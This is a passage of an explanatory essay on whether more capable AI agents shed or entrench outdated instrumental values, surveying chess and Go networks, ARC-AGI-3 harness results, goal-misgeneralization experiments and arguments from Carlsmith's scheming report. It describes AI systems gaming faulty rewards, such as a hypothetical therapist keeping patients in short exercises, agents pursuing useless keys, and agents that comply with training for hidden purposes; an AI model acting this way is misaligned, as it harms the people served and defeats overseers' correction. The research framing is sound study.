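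These networks clearly store more chess knowledge than their predecessors, but their ratings do not give us measure (c). For that, we would need to know how much stronger each network becomes when it can search, and whether this gain shrinks from one generation to the next. The history of Stockfish suggests that stored knowledge and search both add to playing strength. Its developers added a neural network to improve its evaluations, but it still relied on search in 2025, when it was the strongest chess program.

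### Look-ahead inside the network

A network without explicit search may still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a Leela network that processes the board's 64 squares much as a language model processes 64 words. At each layer, the network holds a set of numbers for every square.

Jenner and colleagues tested how much each square mattered by replacing the network's internal numbers for that square with numbers from a different position and measuring how much the network's choice of move changed. Squares where a piece would land on a later turn had an unusually large influence on the current move. They also found components that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. Finally, they trained a simple program to predict the best move two turns ahead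 from the network's internal numbers, and it did so with 92% accuracy.

The 92% alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses. The experiment with replaced numbers is stronger evidence, since interfering with the future squares changed the network's choice. But Jenner and colleagues deliberately selected puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves, and the 92% applies only where the network found a single best line, so their results show that the network can look ahead but not that it usually does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies a great deal between positions.

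This makes measure (a), the share of decisions made without deliberation, hard to apply. If the network works out consequences during its single pass through its layers, it deliberates by the definition used for people, even though someone who saw only its moves would conclude that it never does. Training stored a method of looking ahead as well as the results of looking ahead. Measure (b), the amount of thinking per decision, is simpler to apply. BT4 uses all 15 of its layers for every move, however easy or hard the position is, whereas strong human players take longer when they have more to gain from thinking.

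Even when a network looks ahead, it may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the right move and then loses it. The paper concludes that learned priors, the network's stored expectations about which moves are good, override the look-ahead. The chess experts who missed the three-move checkmate are a rough parallel, because they too could have found it but were drawn to something more familiar.

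### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge to see what experts had learned, and computer scientists have run similar tests on language models. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 familiar tasks. In one, models had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1. Another task involved chess with the knights and bishops on each other's starting squares.

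GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did better on the altered tasks than it could have by reciting familiar answers, but consistently and substantially worse than on the normal versions. The drop shows that much of GPT-4's skill at addition was specific to base 10. As with the bridge experts, the drop alone doesn't show that the system is rigid, since a person who has added in base 10 since childhood would also make more mistakes in base 9.

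A related dispute was about analogies between strings of letters. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* should become *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Critics scrambled the alphabet, so that *t* might follow *l*, and argued that language models had only learned the usual order. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence that models could also solve the scrambled versions.

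All of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have long since surpassed. It also doesn't measure whether a model keeps using a method after noticing that the method has failed. The closest tests are modelled on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a better one.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on maths problems. Worked examples improved the models' answers without changing how many steps they took. The models needed several steps for problems that people can solve in one, which the paper takes as a sign of mental sets. I don't find this convincing, because a language model may need to write out the extra steps to reach the right answer, whereas Luchins's participants used a long method when a short one would have worked just as well.

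*MedEinst* (2026), which is closer to the original idea, tested whether models would abandon a familiar diagnosis when a case contained subtle evidence against it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than weaker models at ordinary diagnosis but wrongly kept the familiar diagnosis 60.90% of the time, significantly more often than they did. The paper found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its resistance to this error. It also says that scaling makes models more susceptible, a stronger claim than a missing correlation can support.

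Gemini's result may have another explanation. A weak medical model may avoid the wrong diagnosis because it never learned the one that the misleading cues suggest, much as the smothered mate did not hurt the weakest chess players' performance. To separate resistance from ignorance, researchers would have to compare how often each model solves the altered case with how often it solves an equally difficult case without misleading cues.

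These tests most resemble measure (d), persistence after a means has stopped working. But the goal in every MedEinst case is still the correct diagnosis, so the models' mistakes are evidence about outdated patterns, not outdated values.

### Games that nobody has explained

For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test of general intelligence, the ARC Prize Foundation invented a set of small, turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to work out the controls, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model scored 0.50% when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

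By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and this one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Sol's 7.8% with 99.9% for Astra. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

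The harness matters because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game again from its notes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. Some of the early failures therefore resembled a shortage of working memory more than an inability to learn something new.

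ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before acting, so this is one of the few tests directly relevant to measure (c).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra lost nearly half its score when effort went from maximum to none. It scored even lower at low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With the Provider Adapter, reducing effort hardly changed the score. But even with effort set to "none", Astra could still deliberate by writing notes about the game's rules and planning several moves in them, so the Provider Adapter result doesn't show that it solved the games from stored patterns.

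The result for measure (b) also depends on what we count. With the Standard harness, the run with no reasoning effort cost $49,791, while the run at maximum effort cost $26,098, probably because a model that thinks less before each move needs many more moves. Thinking per move and thinking per game can change in opposite directions, just as the four-in-a-row learners spent less time on each move while looking further ahead.

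Astra's notes show that it recorded each game's objects and rules in its own shorthand and used this to plan sequences of moves. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it built search programs and planners for particular games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels. A system that only matched new games to old ones would not need to build a planner for each game, so Astra seems to have improved since March at working out solutions as well as recalling them.

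Other models have since caught up. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The page doesn't list the harness used for each score, and it seems to mix harnesses, since its GPT-6 score matches the Provider Adapter result and its GPT-5.6 score matches the Standard harness result. So these scores shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

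The same page allows a comparison between two models that look alike on ARC Prize's earlier tests, which were not interactive:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

If both models used the same harness, their skill at the older puzzles barely predicted how well they would explore an unfamiliar game. One model's score here is 28 times the other's. A difference in harness could explain some of that gap, but Sol's score only tripled when OpenAI changed its settings.

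High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that the best models can now learn new rules quickly, but weaker evidence about what happens when new rules contradict old ones. The games were designed to require little prior knowledge, so a model has few habits to overcome, whereas the bridge experts had habits from years of play. ARC Prize also notes that, unlike most of the real world, the games have fixed goals and always respond the same way to the same action.

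### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A Go program can be far better than any person and still have a serious gap in its stored patterns. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and amateurs could beat it. Yet it won more than 99% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

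More search hardly helped, probably because KataGo's search depends on the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches. If the network wrongly evaluates an unusual arrangement of stones, it will make the same error three moves later, and the search won't detect the danger until it gets close to the loss. The clerk who planned one step ahead and then used an outdated value for the stamp made the same kind of mistake.

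More training helped only partly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on positions people constructed to expose the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some protected the program against known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one. The programs seem to have learned particular exceptions without learning what they had in common.

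This is a harsher test than human experts normally face. A Go champion might also have weaknesses that an opponent could find by playing millions of practice games against an exact copy of him. But the champion could notice after two or three strange defeats that something was wrong and change how he played, whereas KataGo's network stays the same between games unless someone retrains it.

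## Would a more capable AI agent shed or deepen its cached instrumental values?

One argument that AI agents would keep pursuing means that no longer served their goals, and that more capable agents would do so more, starts from human experts. It needs four premises:

1. People rely more on stored patterns as they become more competent.
2. Whatever causes this in people also operates in AI agents.
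3. What they store includes values as well as movements, facts and links from situation to action.
4. Stored values outlast their usefulness.

There is a strong case that time pressure hurts experts' performance less than other people's, at least on familiar problems. But the claim that experts deliberate less is weak, because strong chess players look at least as far ahead as weaker ones, and looking ahead still improves their moves.

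Like human experts, AI agents save time and computation by storing answers, but the human limit on working memory, which also causes chunking, doesn't directly apply to them.

We can be most confident that an agent stores values when its designers built a component for them, as in AlphaZero, whose network estimates who will win. Language models in use usually have no such component. If a language model persists with a useless action, it may be following a stored value, a habit or a pattern in its text. Research on people faces the same uncertainty.

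There is good evidence that stored values outlast their usefulness in some rats, but the evidence in people is weak. Most attempts to produce such persistence through longer training have failed, and doctors who keep using discredited treatments may have other reasons. Persistence alone also wouldn't show that experts hold outdated values more firmly than other people do. If everyone's stored values were equally slow to change, experts would have more outdated ones.

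If one of the premises fails, AI agents could still keep outdated values for reasons of their own.

### When a better agent stops checking

The rule for when to think again is that an agent should check a stored value if it expects checking to prevent a larger loss than it causes. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 10 and a check always finds the right answer.

| Agent | Chance that a stored value is wrong | Loss avoided by checking | Cost of checking | Does checking pay? |
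|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Stronger | 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| Stronger, with cheaper checks | 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 | Yes |

Greater capability reduces both the benefit of checking and the effort it takes, so whether checking remains worthwhile depends on which falls faster. In this example, the chance of error falls to a twentieth of what it was. Checking is still worthwhile only if the effort falls from 1 to below 0.1.

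Now suppose that the world changes and stored values become wrong half the time, but the agents still assume the old error rates. The next table adds up the losses from mistakes and checks over 100 decisions.

| Agent | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, always checks | 100 | 100 |
| Stronger, never checks | 10 | 500 |
| Stronger, always checks because checks are cheap | 5 | 5 |

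The stronger agent that never checks used to do ten times better than the weak one but now does five times worse. It applies the rule correctly but with an outdated error rate, like the clerk who hasn't heard about a new regulation. It will soon revise that rate if it can see its mistakes, but otherwise nothing will lead it to re-examine the rate.

### Why training might deepen them

This example supports the view that capability deepens stored values, because an agent that is nearly always right has little reason to check. Training might also turn a means into something the agent wants for its own sake. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. During that time, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely and bad stacking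 less likely.

Carlsmith doubts that the altruist would keep the same values and only become very good at stacking bricks. The altruist might also come to love good brickwork and feel revulsion at bad brickwork. He thinks this is more plausible if a mind doesn't store its goals separately, and if the tastes and habits of attention that make up a skill also make up what the person cares about. He calls this "messy goal-directedness". He also points out that an agent that goes along with training for some further purpose has to put effort into reasoning about that purpose. An agent that wants what the training rewards avoids that effort, so training may favour it.

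The thought experiment is only an intuition about a case nobody has seen, and the machine in it rewards the act of stacking itself. When developers reward only the end, training strengthens a means because it leads to that end. But if the means led to the end in every training case, an agent that valued the means for its own sake could score as well as one that didn't, and training would not favor either.

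*What goals will AIs have?* (2025) lists hypotheses about a future AI system trained on many kinds of task. One is that the system might come to value useful things for their own sake. Learning and resources help with most tasks, so it might develop something like curiosity or a drive to accumulate resources. It might also come to value a proxy, something that was correlated with reward in training. If it had played thousands of video games, a score counter in its office chat program might distract it from its work.

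Three contributors put the chance that such goals would feature prominently at 50%, 80% and 50%, and said they were extremely uncertain. Their category is also wider than cached instrumental values, because it includes things like a score counter, which only records success, as well as things like a key in a game, which helps to bring it about.

### Why varied training might remove them

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues the opposite. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose whole mind serves one explicitly represented goal. The post accepts that agents may start out as shard theory describes them, with many separate values and rules of thumb, called shards, that reward has built up in particular situations. In a narrow environment, these rules can work as well as planning, and faster. But if training is varied enough, every rule of thumb will fail somewhere, and training will correct the agent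 each time. An agent that works out what serves the goal in each situation will need the least correction.

In the discussion below the post, its author argues that an agent can't store in memory a rule for every situation in a sufficiently varied world, so training would have to build something that produces new rules as needed and can suppress or edit old ones. The author thinks only such training could produce a generally intelligent agent, so an agent should start to shed outdated rules at the same time as it becomes more capable.

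In a small experiment, varied training kept agents from pursuing an instrumental goal after it had stopped being useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a simple game that gives a point for each apple and takes one away for each collision with a monster. Shields earn no points, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced periods without monsters, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The longer games had given them experience of shields being useless, and the experiment doesn't show that a more capable agent would lose interest in shields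 without that experience.

A critic in the discussion objects that training can correct only what the agent does. Suppose developers take MuZero, a chess program that has learned to protect its king, and start rewarding it only for sending the king out undefended. MuZero never does this, so it never receives the reward that would change its behavior. Protecting the king was a means to winning, and its stored value would survive for the same reason that the clerk's stored value survived a year's leave.

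The author replies that such leftovers at least don't grow. If a racing program has learned to drive in a needless circle before winning, training that rewards winning will tend to shorten the circle.

The critic's other objection is that an agent can understand exactly what its training rewards and still want something else. That objection matters more for terminal values than for outdated estimates. An agent that plans well has reason to drop a means once it sees that the means no longer serves its goals, whatever they are. But if it has come to want the means for its own sake, better planning will help it get more. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about agents that plan with a model of the world. If the part that judges outcomes is biased, a better model could make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

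### Storing more and overriding better

An agent could also store more values as it improves and get better at setting them aside. AlphaZero's network and search worked together in this way, and the critic of wrapper-minds suggests a similar arrangement for agents in general. The agent would still act on stored rules, but one of them would be to think hard in an unfamiliar situation. It would then plan, store the resulting new rules, and carry on as before.

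Such an agent can override an outdated value only if something prompts it to think, and a familiar situation may not. Random spot checks avoid this problem. Suppose the stronger agent checks one decision in 20, and each check counts as a loss of 0.2. Before the change, its total loss per 100 decisions rises only from 10 to 10.5. After the change, it takes 40 decisions on average to find an outdated value and loses about 190 in that time. Without spot checks, it would keep losing 5 per decision. One surprise could be an ordinary error, so in practice the agent might wait for two or three before checking every decision.

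Developers can also build in a review before high-stakes decisions, as a commenter on *What goals will AIs have?* proposes. The commenter warns that the agent has to ask the right question during the review. If it asks whether an action is "helpful, harmless, and honest", it may approve something it would have stopped if it had asked what its developers intended. The review can also fail, as the clerk's planning did, if the agent looks only one step ahead.

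### A reward that mixes means with ends

The central example in Marklund and colleagues is often relevant to these arguments, but its fault lies in the reward, not in what the agent has stored. The example has three states, called waiting, means and goal. In the waiting state, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave has a small chance of success, say 1%. If it succeeds, it moves to the means state, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can move to the goal state, where it earns a large reward, say 20, and then returns to waiting.

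A full round takes 102 steps on average, with 100 spent waiting, one at the means and one at the goal. An agent that always moves on earns 19 per round, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for being at the means instead of the true reward of −1.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Faulty reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.19 | 0.21 |
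| Stays at the means | −1 | 1 |

An agent trained on the faulty reward stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible result by the true reward. With these numbers, a mistaken reward of just 0.2 would be enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues find that the error is this harmful when the agent can't visit the goal often but can stay at the means or easily return to it, even though doing so achieves little in itself.

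Their hypothetical AI therapist meets both conditions. It treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who start by resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute and build up to longer periods. If it gets a reward each time a patient resists briefly, it may keep assigning short exercises, because a cured patient leaves and its reward from that patient stops.

Developers can accidentally introduce this error when they learn a reward from people's choices, as happened with the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose people choose steps for what they lead to, but a program assumes they choose them for immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learned reward then matches the long-run value, apart from a constant.

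None of this requires the agent to have an outdated cached value. An agent trained on the true reward would also store a high value for the means, about 18.6 above the waiting state in this example, but it would still move on at once because it can collect that value only by reaching the goal. The example also shows how greater capability can worsen the results of a faulty reward. A clumsy agent that sometimes moved from the means to the goal by accident would earn more true reward than one that maximised the faulty reward perfectly.

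### How AI agents differ from people

Several differences weaken the comparison with human experts, and most of them could lead a more capable agent either to shed its cached values or to deepen them. In the table, "weights" are the strengths of a network's connections.

| Difference | How it could preserve a stored value | How it could remove one |
|---|---|---|
| Developers often leave an agent's weights fixed after training | Failures in use don't lower the value | Years of use don't strengthen it |
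| Many copies of an agent share the same weights | All the copies make the same mistake | One correction reaches every copy |
| Developers choose the training cases | They may leave out the case in which the means fails | They can add thousands of such cases |
| Language models learn from other people's writing | A model can pick up a value without ever using the means | A model can read that the means no longer works |

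An agent with fixed weights can still make some adjustments by reasoning about its situation or keeping notes. The weights may also change. In the scenario behind *What goals will AIs have?*, developers update them fairly often.

An agent that keeps learning can recover from a mistake, but possibly too late. Shah and colleagues trained one that earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was bad at chopping, chopping faster always helped. As it became more skilled, the same rule became harmful. It cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it cut down every tree and could never recover.

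### Devaluation tests for AI agents

Researchers could test AI agents more thoroughly than rats or people, because they can copy an agent and treat each copy differently. A full test might go like this:

1. Train agents of different capability to collect keys that open chests. Reward only the opening of chests, and save copies at several points in training.
2. Make the chests worthless for some copies, and change the locks for others so that keys no longer open them. Tell some copies about the change and let others find out.
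3. Count the useless keys that each copy collects and measure how far it goes out of its way for them. Compare it with a copy whose keys still work, and see whether it also collects objects that never had a use.
4. Let the copies see repeatedly that the keys achieve nothing, and give some of them more time to reason.

Ordinary training usually increases capability and practice together, so researchers would have to vary them separately to learn how each affects a cached value. If more capable agents collected fewer useless keys after the same amount of practice, capability would have helped them shed the value. If agents of equal capability collected more useless keys after longer practice, practice would have entrenched it. Existing experiments cover only parts of such a test.

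In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a maze game called Keys and Chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the agent earned rewards only for opening chests. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

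The agent had never met surplus keys in training and had no signal that the situation had changed. Keys still opened chests, but there were now more keys than it could use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why the choice of maze matters. An agent that values keys for themselves behaves much like one that wants only chests when the maze has three keys and ten chests, but it makes long detours for keys it can't use when the maze has ten keys and three chests.

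In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues examined stored values directly. They trained an agent in the game CoinRun to reach a coin that always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The agent had one network for choosing moves and another for estimating value. The value estimate was high near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The agent still had the outdated value, but that value didn't direct its movements at that point. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to ignore the coin.

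Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and had learned to follow a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following it and losing points, even though it could observe those losses. It could have explored for itself, but it had never trained with a partner that it should have ignored.

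*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B in a similar way. The model could see a whole maze as text and had to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It rarely made wasteful moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. An agent indifferent between the routes would collect it about half the time.

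Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it acquired its attraction to keys without practising this task. In most runs the model ignored the useless key, so the attraction was usually weak enough to override.

Other tests have an agent pursue a means for a while and then tell it to stop. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), language models first had to reduce emissions as a step towards making a profit. Once emissions passed a threshold, the models were supposed to notice and return to maximising profit. Unlike the older GPT-4o mini, newer models consistently recognised that the goal had changed, but most still made some choices that didn't fit the new goal. In a 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently stopped making such choices within ten steps of the change. This is some evidence that newer models adjust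 better, but they differ from older ones in more than capability, and in a related test success depended on which company made the model.

These models may have been continuing a pattern in the conversation instead of following a value stored in their weights. *Technical Report* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the test, attributes the drift mainly to models matching their past behaviour. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect after showing Gopher, a DeepMind language model, only ten dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before adding them. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting a fresh conversation that states only the new goal. The old behaviour would persist there only if it came from a value stored in the weights.
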